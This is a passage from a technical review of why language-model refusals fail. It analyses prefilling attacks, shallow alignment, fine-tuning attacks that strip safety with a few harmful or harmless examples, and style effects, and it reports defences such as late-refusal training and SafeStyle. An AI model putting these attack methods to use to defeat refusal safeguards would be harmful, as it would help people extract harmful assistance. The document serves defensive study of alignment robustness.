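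Prefilling also has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to customers as a way to get answers in a fixed format, skip preambles and keep a character consistent in role-play. A prompt that asks the model to begin with "Sure" is not prefilling, because the model can still begin with a refusal.

In the causal graph, prefilling sets part of the output instead of the request, so it breaks the own-answer condition. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on Llama 2 7B Chat in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The model gave almost no harmful answers when it began the answer itself, but gave harmful answers to 42% of the same requests when its first five tokens were prefilled.

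### Who can prefill an answer

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the model's whole input, including the start of its answer. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 such models from six developers. They found that all were vulnerable and that larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

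A company that hosts a model can reject requests that include a prefilled answer, and Anthropic now does. In 2024, Qi and colleagues named Claude as a closed model whose interface accepted prefilled answers. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reports in its release notes *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling on any host. In June 2026, a user complaining on a Google developer forum, in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, quoted the error message, which requires a conversation to end with the user's message.

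According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 also reject a request if the customer sends back a passage of the model's reasoning after editing an earlier part of the conversation. Other companies set their own rules, so a prefilling result for one hosted model may not apply to another.

### A product over tokens

The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

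π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) · π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) · π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training can make a harmful answer improbable by lowering any of these factors. To see why it matters which ones, we can divide a harmful answer into an agreeing opening and a harmful continuation, and compare two ways of training the same model:

| Model | Opening | Continuation, given the opening | Harmful answer | Harmful answer after prefilling |
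|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Training lowers the first factor | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| Training lowers the second factor | 0.5 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |

Without an attack, both trained models give a harmful answer nine times in 10,000, so an ordinary safety test can't distinguish them. Prefilling sets the first factor, the probability that the model begins a harmful answer, to 1. The model that relied on this factor loses all its protection, while the other still stops giving the harmful answer after the opening.

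Qi and colleagues introduced the term shallow alignment for training that mainly lowers the early factors. To find out whether real models are like this, they took the 330 harmful requests in a collection called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to them. At each position in these answers, they compared the next-token probabilities of a model with refusal training, p, and its base version without it, q. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

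D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)],

which sums over all tokens v in the vocabulary and is zero when the two distributions are the same. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

The base models could also continue a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned how to continue a refusal during pre-training, so refusal training could succeed by supplying the first words. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with one of two stock phrases.

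### Refusals that begin late

If the weakness lies in the later factors, training on those factors should repair it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half of the time, the model learned to refuse at once. Otherwise it learned to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k drawn at random from 1 to 100, by minimising

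−log π_θ(r | x, h₁, …, h_k).

The resulting text breaks off in the middle of harmful instructions and turns into an apology. People rarely write anything like this, so it is unlikely to appear in ordinary training data. The training set also included harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its other behaviour the same.

| Harmful tokens fixed | Attack success before | After late-refusal training |
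|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Before the extra training, most of the damage came from the first five tokens. Even with 40 tokens fixed, the model avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time, so some protection may extend past the opening. The late-refusal training reduced general quality only slightly. A judge comparing Llama's answers with an older model's preferred Llama's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

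It also reduced the success of GCG suffixes on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%. This makes sense if a suffix works partly by getting the model to open with agreement, since the model has now learned to recover from such openings. Some attacks still succeed, which is consistent with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix does more than produce an agreeing opening.

The protection weakens as the prefilled text gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled up to 2,500 tokens of harmful answers and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal. After 500 prefilled tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with late-refusal training refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the collection, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that still accepted prefilling, refused fewer than 25% after 100 prefilled tokens.

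Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that late-refusal training protected Llama 2 less when harmful text appeared at positions the training examples had not covered. As with many-shot attacks, training on an attack seems to help mainly within the range the examples cover.

Examples in the prompt can also teach a model to refuse late, without changing its weights. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) fixed the first six tokens of the answer and placed one of two kinds of example before the request. The assistant in the examples either refuses at once or starts to agree and then refuses, using a word such as "however". For Vicuna 7B, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 92.5% without examples, 93.7% with immediate refusals and 15.2% with late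 refusals.

The plain refusals presumably failed because they showed the model how to refuse at the start of an answer, and the attacker had already filled that position. But the result varied between models. Plain refusals reduced the rate from 87% to 28% for Falcon 7B, while neither kind of example helped Mistral 7B much. Examples that turn back also made most models refuse many more harmless requests.

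### Why training mostly changes the first tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to what models encounter in training. Supervised training data doesn't include answers that begin harmfully and end in a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always begins with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

Preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers, may add to this. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the features that distinguish the preferred answer are often concentrated in its early tokens.

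Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a further explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that early tokens in a training example produce stronger gradients, and so change the weights more, because they influence every later prediction, while later tokens contribute only to their own. On this account, refusal training thoroughly changes the start of the answer but leaves later positions only partly trained.

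One experiment penalised each token that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favoured more than the Instruct version did, in proportion to the difference, as the Instruct version generated its answer. When attackers supplied the first four tokens of the answer, their success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2% with the penalty. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.0% to 66.8%.

This method can only amplify differences that already exist. Refusal training must therefore have changed the later positions in a useful direction, but too weakly to produce a refusal without amplification. The result is evidence that training was incomplete at these positions, but it does not establish that the gradients were the cause.

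Lyu and colleagues give a more specific reason for the weak gradients. If a model gives the next token of a refusal the probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. A first token with a probability of 2% produces a gradient of −0.98, while a later token with a probability of 99% produces only −0.01. Because the base model already continues refusals well, it learns very little from the later tokens.

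They prove that training stays shallow if these later probabilities are close to 1. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled around 0.5. The gradient is then −0.5, which is smaller in magnitude than at the start but far from zero. The proof describes an idealised case, so real training probably reaches the later tokens to some extent.

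For reinforcement learning, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the gradient at each position exactly. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. The contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is

E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log π_θ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))],

where Cov is the covariance over the possible choices of token t. If some choices lead to more harm than others, the covariance tells training which ones to discourage. But suppose that after "I cannot help with that" every likely continuation is harmless, and that after "Sure, here is" every likely continuation is equally harmful. The next token then makes no difference to hₜ, the covariance is zero, and training has no reason to change anything at that position.

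Young proves that longer training or better optimisation can't overcome this, because the objective contains no signal there. One remedy is to reward recovery after a harmful opening, as late-refusal training in effect does. Young's version adds a constant β to the log odds that the next token begins a refusal. If the base model would begin a refusal 1% of the time, β = 5 multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises the probability to 60%.

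The zero gradient depends on the assumption that the opening settles whether the answer is harmful. A model that sometimes abandoned a harmful opening by itself would receive some signal at later positions. The assumption is roughly true because models tend to continue an opening, a tendency that Lyu and colleagues measured.

### Whether the intent fades

According to the shallow alignment account, prefilling works because refusal training left some of the model's behavior unchanged. Zhou and colleagues propose instead that the prefilled opening weakens the model's representation of the harmful intent, an effect they call semantic representation decay.

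Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They trained a linear probe on the model's last-layer hidden states to tell the two groups apart at the end of the request, and it was over 98% accurate. They then forced every answer to begin with "Sure, here is" and applied the same probe to the later tokens. Its accuracy dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing, and the two groups merged on a two-dimensional map of the hidden states. They conclude that the style of compliance overwrites the intent.

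However, a probe can fail because the model encodes the intent differently after the opening. Suppose a hidden state has two components. At the end of the request, it is (1, 0) for harmful requests and (−1, 0) for harmless ones, so the probe learns to classify a request as harmful if the first component is positive. After the opening, the state is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (3, −1) for harmless ones. The probe now classifies every request as harmful and is correct half of the time, although the second component separates the two groups perfectly.

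The map does not rule this out, because it keeps only the two directions in which the states vary most, and the intent may lie along another. The choice of layer also matters. The last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, which is the same for harmful and harmless requests while the model processes "Sure, here is". Earlier layers could keep information that is not needed for that prediction.

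The model also doesn't depend on the newest hidden state alone, since attention can still reach the unchanged hidden states of the request.

In their next step, Zhou and colleagues assume that the hidden states still contain the intent after the opening. For a new training method, they train a second probe, a small neural network, on hidden states from the unmodified model, including states recorded after agreeing openings and partly written answers. If the opening had erased the intent, this probe could not detect it. The theorem they invoke also requires hidden states that contain both content and style. But success after partly written harmful answers would be weak evidence about the original request, since the probe could detect harm in the answer itself.

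Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained probes at the later positions, using 600,000 hidden states from 30,000 conversations. They took the marker that normally comes before the model's turn and inserted it again partway through the answer. Probes that read this marker did better than probes that read the last token of the partly written answer, and reached over 99.5% accuracy in a range of model families. On a map of one model's hidden states, the two groups mixed more at the last token as the answer grew longer, but separated more clearly at the markers.

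So harm becomes harder to read at the newest token, which is partly what Zhou and colleagues observed, but the model can still infer it from the text. The markers contain no information about harm, and inserting them changes no weights, yet they often led the model to stop and refuse. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. These experiments can't determine whether the model responds to the intent of the request or to the harm already visible in the answer, but either is grounds to refuse.

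Shallow alignment fits these results better than a loss of information does. The model normally decides whether to refuse at the start of its turn, and the markers prompt it to decide again.

Researchers could find out what happens to the intent itself by training a new probe at each position and layer, using only openings that reveal nothing about the request. If these probes stay accurate on new requests, the encoding has moved. If they all fail at the newest token, the intent has faded there, though the model could still recover it from earlier tokens.

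### Moving the decision

If the start of an answer controls the rest, developers can also use it for safety. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to begin each answer with a short assessment of what the user wants and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. The reward depended only on whether the decision was right for that conversation and whether a reply followed.

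The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. Averaged over five test collections, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. Refusals of harmless questions on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

Training changed the models most in the assessment and the decision, where one would now expect shallow alignment to appear. Ma and colleagues also overwrote the decision and let the model continue, which made replies safer or less safe depending on the new decision. A forced refusal led to a safe reply every time, even before training. In the causal graph, they intervened on R, held the request and the weights fixed, and observed the effect on the answer.

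The same dependence limits the method's value against prefilling. An attacker who can write the start of the answer can also write the decision.

### Whether the opening becomes a style

Late-refusal training resembles training on pairs that separate content from style. The request stays the same, the opening of the answer varies, and the right response is always a refusal. With enough different openings, the model might learn to ignore them, as it should ignore a request's tone.

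Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained models in this way as part of a defense against attackers who edit the refusal direction out of the weights. At every training step, they drew a new agreeing opening for each harmful request and trained the model to refuse after it. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5 7B's answers to prefilled requests averaged 0.101 without a defense and 0.022 with theirs. The defense also altered the model's hidden states, so the openings may not account for the whole difference.

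After such training, the opening behaves somewhat like a style variable, because it varies while the correct response stays the same. It doesn't follow that prefilling originally worked through style. In ordinary training data, agreeing openings go with help and apologetic ones with refusals because the opening results from the decision to help or refuse, which depends on the content. In the causal graph, style is independent of content and affects the request, not the answer.

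Pairing openings only with harmful requests also leaves the separation incomplete, because a model could learn to refuse whenever somebody appears to have inserted an opening, whatever the request. To prevent this, developers would have to begin answers to harmless requests with the same openings and train the model to keep helping. Zhou and colleagues describe this balanced design for their second probe. In Brugere and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%, but testing for this problem would require prefilling the answers to harmless requests as well.

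A model can also become resistant to prefilling without training on any openings. Brugere and colleagues compared their method with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's hidden states during training. Latent adversarial training reduced the harm score under prefilling to 0.002, lower than their own method did, but the share of coherent answers fell from 99.0% to 86.5%. Resistance to prefilling alone therefore does not show that a model has learned to treat openings as style. Better evidence would be a model that ignores kinds of openings that were not in its training, for both harmful and harmless requests.

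## Fine-tuning attacks

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. An attacker who can fine-tune a model can train it first and then ask for what they want in plain words, without having to disguise the request, fill the context or begin the answer. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, and some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models.

Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can make a model comply with many other harmful requests. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned several open models on ten harmful examples. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 70.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and Gemma 2 9B with 69%, although none of these requests were among the ten examples.

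Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also make a model answer harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra refusal training beforehand helped little. Two versions, one trained on 256 further refusals and the other on 10,000, gave no harmful answers before the fine-tuning, but gave them to 85.7% and 59.6% of requests afterwards.

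This fine-tuning also damaged the Instruct model's general ability, lowering its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4%, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data can therefore remove refusals by accident.

Harmful and harmless data may work in the same way in fine-tuning attacks. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), both can train a model to shift from refusing requests to answering them. In the paper's account, this shift carries over to harmful requests only if the model cannot fit the training examples by relying on a superficial feature of the inputs instead.

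### Editing a coefficient

Fine-tuning breaks the same-weights condition. The text x stays the same while the weights change from θ to θ′:

P(refuse | X = x, θ′) < P(refuse | X = x, θ)

A fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights. No value of the content or style variables describes this change, and the familiar-variation condition does not apply. The other two conditions hold because the user still asks for the same thing and the model still writes the whole answer.

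In the worked example, the attacker edits a coefficient of the refusal score instead of an input. To make the example slightly more realistic, we can replace c with the model's own estimate of it, ĉ, and suppose that this estimate is always right before the attack. The score is then 4ĉ + 3s − 5, and fine-tuning could lower it in several ways:

| Change to the model | Harmful, blunt: refusal rate | Harmful, mild: refusal rate | Can a probe still read harm? |
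|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 27% | Yes |
| ĉ is always 0 | 12% | 0.7% | No |
| Weight on ĉ falls from 4 to 0 | 12% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Weight on s falls from 3 to −1 | 12% | 27% | Yes |

All three changes reduce refusals of the blunt harmful request from 88% to 12%. Each request has the same refusal rate whether the model stops recognising harm or still recognises it but no longer uses it to decide whether to refuse, so these two changes can be distinguished only by examining the hidden states. A change in the weight on style can be identified from refusal rates, because they fall for blunt requests and stay the same for mild ones.

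### Whether the model still recognises harm

The best test so far comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets. Three are general instruction datasets, including Alpaca, and two cover the narrow tasks of solving mathematics word problems (GSM8K) and answering medical exam questions (MedQA). In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

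For each original model, they trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests and then applied these probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. A fresh probe might find the information even if the model now encoded it differently, whereas a frozen one tests whether the original encoding survives. They read the hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last template token, where the model starts its answer. Their measure is the gap between the average probe scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. The table gives the median as a share of the original model's value:

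| Fine-tuned versions | Last token of the request | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |

Probes at the end of the request worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last template token, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed where they were. In versions with weakened refusal, the probe at that token missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when it kept its original threshold. Versions with larger increases in compliance had less separation between harmful and harmless requests at that token (rank correlation −0.87).

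We would expect this if fine-tuning lowered the weight on ĉ but left ĉ itself unchanged. A general drop in the tendency to refuse, such as a lower constant in the score, should have affected the harmless requests too.

Fine-tuning disturbs the last template token even when refusal survives. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation there, falling to 0.72 where refusal survived and 0.58 where it weakened. But the harm probe tracked the loss of refusal much more closely.

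There are two reasons for caution about the probe results. First, a probe can detect information in the hidden states that the model does not use. Second, the harmful requests came from different collections than the harmless ones, so the probe may have picked up differences in wording as well as harm. Cao and colleagues found the same contrast on requests from other sources, though the probe was weaker on these to begin with.

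Guo and colleagues had already argued for this explanation, which they call a failure of routing. The model still represents harm, but the representation no longer leads to a refusal. Their main evidence is that refusal is easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model from scratch what is harmful. However, the tests after the safety training measured general ability, not whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

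They also forced answers to begin with a stock apology, which cut the success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. This is weaker evidence, because Qi and colleagues found that even base models without refusal training nearly always continue such an opening with a refusal. The apology could therefore work whether or not the model detected the harm.

### Where refusal is lost

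Guo and colleagues locate the damage from fine-tuning in the last layers. They copied the hidden state at the start of the answer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusing and complying words. But the model computes its next word directly from that state, so copying it should restore nearly all of the margin no matter which layer the change began in.

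Their other argument concerns sharpness, a measure of how strongly small changes in the weights affect the probability of a refusal. After fine-tuning, sharpness in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science questions. They calculated it from the gradients of refusals, which tend to grow as refusals become less probable, so the increase may be partly a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

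In other measurements, the change appears earlier in the network. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, the versions that lost refusal began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. Asif and Amiri measured five of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and found the largest change in layer 16.

They generalised the refusal direction to a small set of directions and tracked alignment and drift. Alignment is the cosine between the hidden state for a harmful request and its projection onto the original refusal directions. To measure drift, they recomputed the refusal directions from the fine-tuned model and measured how far these had turned from the originals, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (perpendicular).

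| Training steps | Alignment | Drift | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% |

Harmful requests activated the old refusal directions less, and the directions also moved. Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples produced the same pattern. The resulting models' answers still scored 0.87 to 0.89 out of 1 for showing some awareness that the request was harmful, which fits the finding that recognition of harm survives fine-tuning.

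Asif and Amiri also intervened in training, since three quantities changing together don't establish a cause. They penalized changes to hidden states along the refusal directions but not in other directions. With a moderate penalty, the attack success rate after 1,000 steps was 12% instead of 41%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. A stronger penalty reduced the attack success rate to 7%, the level before fine-tuning, but lowered performance to 0.749. Since the moderate penalty hardly affected what else the model learned, movement along the refusal directions probably causes much of the loss of refusal.

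### Gradient conflict

One explanation for why harmless training disturbs refusal is gradient conflict, which attributes the effect to particular examples. Training on an example shifts the weights in a direction given by its gradient, so a harmless example whose gradient resembles that of a harmful one has a similar effect. If this is right, removing such examples should keep fine-tuning safe.

Guo and colleagues tested this prediction with two published methods for ranking Alpaca examples by conflict. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random examples or on the 100 with the least conflict:

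| Refusal training before the attack | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 further refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 further refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The least conflicting examples still led the model to answer more than half of the harmful requests, so strong conflict isn't necessary. But choosing examples with little conflict lowered the success rate by as much as 29 points, so Guo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the damage from the different subsets comparable. They also include the most conflicting examples in this claim but give no figures for them.

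Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, tested fine-tuning on examples selected by gradient matching. They rated answers to AdvBench requests for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the average for Llama 3.2 3B from 1.11 to 1.76, while the 100 selected examples raised it to 3.70. For Qwen3 1.7B, the average rose from 1.24 to 2.92 with random examples and 3.68 with selected ones. Gradient conflict seems to matter most when the training is mild enough that random examples leave refusal largely intact.

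A low rank also means only that an example has less conflict than the rest of Alpaca, so it may still have some. Gradients change as the weights change, so an example that is harmless at the first step may become harmful later.

### Curvature

Springer and colleagues build their theory on that last possibility, starting from a puzzle. Refusal appears to depend on a few directions in weight space, so training on unrelated data should almost always miss them. A random step in an n-dimensional space has, on average, only d/n of its squared length in any given d directions. With ten sensitive directions and eight billion weights, that is about one part in a billion.

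To describe sensitivity, they use the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how much the model's answers change when its weights move. For a small change Δθ, the damage to safe behaviour is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small step does the most damage. Let P be the projection onto these directions and g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The theory has three conditions:

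- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all of the sensitivity lies in d directions, each with an eigenvalue of at least λ.
- **Initial orthogonality.** Training starts out almost perpendicular to them: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where ε is small.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards them: ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ. Here ∇g g describes how the gradient changes along its own path.

Fine-tuning can damage safety even when it starts by changing only weights that don't affect safety. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, where a has no effect on safety and b has a large one. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − kab. At first, changing b doesn't affect the loss, so training changes only a. After a short time t, a is about t. Increasing b now lowers the loss too, at a rate of about kt, so b grows to about kt²/2. If the damage to safety is ½λb², it is then about λk²t⁴/8, so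 doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about sixteen.

Springer and colleagues prove the general version. Under the three conditions, the movement into the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least

(γ/2)t² − εt,

apart from terms of order t³. The damage grows with the square of this movement, and hence with the fourth power of t. If ε is above zero, the bound is negative until t exceeds 2ε/γ, so the law covers only a window early in training. The proof treats training as a continuous flow instead of separate steps and, in its simplest form, assumes that the original model is already optimal on the safe behaviour. Because the result is a lower bound, the real damage may grow faster.

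The experiments support the first condition. Using 100 safe answers, Springer and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. They also measured how much the weight changes from fine-tuning on seven datasets overlapped with these directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was larger for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data than for ordinary data. The Alpaca examples chosen by gradient matching did not clearly stand out by this measure, and with LoRA the relation was unclear.

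This overlap describes the final weights, not the path training took to reach them. Training could have moved towards the sensitive directions from the first step, without curvature playing a part. Measuring the third condition would show whether it did, but Springer and colleagues think this would take too much computation. They also didn't compare the course of the damage with a fourth-power curve.

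After an eighth of the training, a fourth-power curve would have reached only 1/4,096 of its final height. The increases in the other studies came earlier. In Cao and colleagues' runs that weakened refusal, compliance had risen 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the steps. In Asif and Amiri's run, nearly half of the increase came in the first 400 of 1,000 steps. These figures don't refute the theorem, which concerns the probabilities of answers very early in training, not compliance over a whole run. But they fit damage that begins at once better than damage that begins only when the path bends.

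Studies disagree about which harmless data weaken a model's safeguards when used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K or MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests in experiments by Cao and colleagues, but with about 35% in experiments by Asif and Amiri. Both groups used LoRA, so other details of the training presumably account for the difference, and a theory based only on the data can't predict it.

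### Fine-tuning on one style

In fine-tuning attacks, style can have an effect through the training data. Suppose harmless training data consist entirely of requests for lists, each with a helpful answer. The model might learn that requests for lists are safe to answer, which corresponds to lowering the weight on s in the worked example.

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) first looked for such an effect in existing models. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven standard collections and had GPT-4o reduce each to its core, removing phrases such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full request than with the core.

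Part of this difference may come from content. A bare phrase that names a weapon is barely a request, so a model can respond without giving harmful help. Xiao and colleagues ran a smaller test in the other direction, adding six styles to 50 core requests. Attack success rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points for lists, 10.2 for poems and 28.7 for Shakespearean English.

They also searched the public instruction data behind the OLMo models. Stylistic phrases that had led to a jailbreak shared more word pairs with these data than phrases that had not. Few jailbreak studies check the training data, and the familiar-variation condition requires this kind of evidence. The evidence is incomplete, though, because they counted how often a phrase occurs but not whether an answer or a refusal follows it.

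Xiao and colleagues then took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca and wrote each in six ways: in its original wording, reduced to its core, and as the core with a request for a list or a poem placed before or after it. GPT-4o wrote the answers. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these sets and tested them on the 2,134 harmful requests, rewritten in the same six ways.

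Attack success rose for every combination of training and test style, so part of the damage did not depend on the two styles matching, but it rose most sharply when they did. Training on lists did the most damage overall, and the damage spread to other styles. Training on the varied original wordings did the least. Whether the stylistic phrase came first or last made little difference. Mixing in instructions without a style reduced the effect.

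A model could produce this result by reacting to a few exact words, like a hidden trigger. To check, Xiao and colleagues paraphrased the request for a list in the test prompts, and attack success still rose considerably. It rose much less when the training and test requests shared only an opening word and not the list format. The model had apparently learned something about lists, not just the phrase that asks for one.

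**The remedy.** Their defense, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples written in the style of the fine-tuning data. They tested it with 10,000 fine-tuning examples per style. The table gives the change in attack success for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the same style as the training data:

| Training style | No defense | Safety examples in ordinary styles | SafeStyle | Limited change to first tokens |
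|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | +0.5 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 | −1.0 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 | −6.5 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 | +0.2 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 | +0.2 |

Ordinary safety examples remove most of the damage for five of the six styles. Matching the style clearly helps further, especially for poems, but it adds very little on real instruction collections, where styles vary. After fine-tuning on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, the change was +41.6 points without a defense, −3.7 with ordinary safety examples and −4.5 with SafeStyle.

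The last column shows results for a method from Qi and colleagues that limits how far fine-tuning can change the first tokens of an answer. The method doesn't take style into account, yet it prevented almost all of the damage in this model, though the model usually learned the new style somewhat less well. This suggests that even when the damage appears in one style, much of it is in how the model begins its answers, as shallow alignment would predict.

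### Which requests fail

If style determines which requests fail after fine-tuning, harmful requests in the training style should succeed far more often than the same requests in other wordings. Xiao and colleagues report the necessary comparison for two of the styles, again for Llama 3.1 8B without a defense:

| Training style | Change for requests in that style | Change for requests in their original wording | Average change over six styles |
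|---|---|---|---|
| News story | +34.2 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +52.3 | +56.3 |

After training on news stories, the model was almost as safe as before unless the request asked for a news story. After training on legal documents, it complied far more often however the request was worded, and matching the legal style raised compliance by only about four more points. Xiao and colleagues don't explain this difference. In terms of the worked example, training on news stories seems to have changed the weight on s, while training on legal documents seems to have changed the weight on ĉ.

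The content-style explanation can describe the news-story model if we take the fine-tuned weights θ′ as given. With these weights, the harmful request becomes more likely to succeed when its style changes to one that went with helpful answers in the training data. The same-request condition is a little doubtful, as it is for role-play, but the other conditions hold.

Style can therefore predict which requests a fine-tuned model will answer, though how well depends on the training data. It can't explain why a model answers a request that it refused in the same words before training, and such requests account for most of the damage in the legal-document model. The change in weights must explain those answers. There is much stronger evidence that the model still has a harm signal but uses it less than there is for any account of how harmless training causes this.

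## Whether "style" can be widened to cover every attack

Defenders of the content-style explanation can try to include suffixes, long contexts and prefilled openings by using "style" in the broad sense, so that each counts as a style that a safe model should ignore.

Researchers differ on what counts as style. Han and colleagues call jailbreaking "a failure of invariance", because the surface of the prompt changes while the harmful intent stays the same. *Hiding in Plain Text* makes a narrower split, between the goal of a request and its framing. Zhou and colleagues count the whole context as style, including the model's answer so far, and support this with a theorem and a training method.

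### The theorem and the training method

Zhou and colleagues write the hidden state in a model's last layer as

h = f(c, s),

where c is the user's intent and s is everything around it. If a user asks for stolen passwords, s has one value after the question alone, another after "Sure" and a third after "Sure, here is". The intent c is the same each time.

They train a probe g whose output should depend on c and not on s, by minimising

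*L*(g) = E‖g(f(c, s)) − g(f(c, s′))‖² + λ · *L*_unif(g).

The first term, the alignment loss, is the squared distance that von Kügelgen and colleagues used. The second, the uniformity loss, replaces their entropy term and penalises outputs that lie close together.

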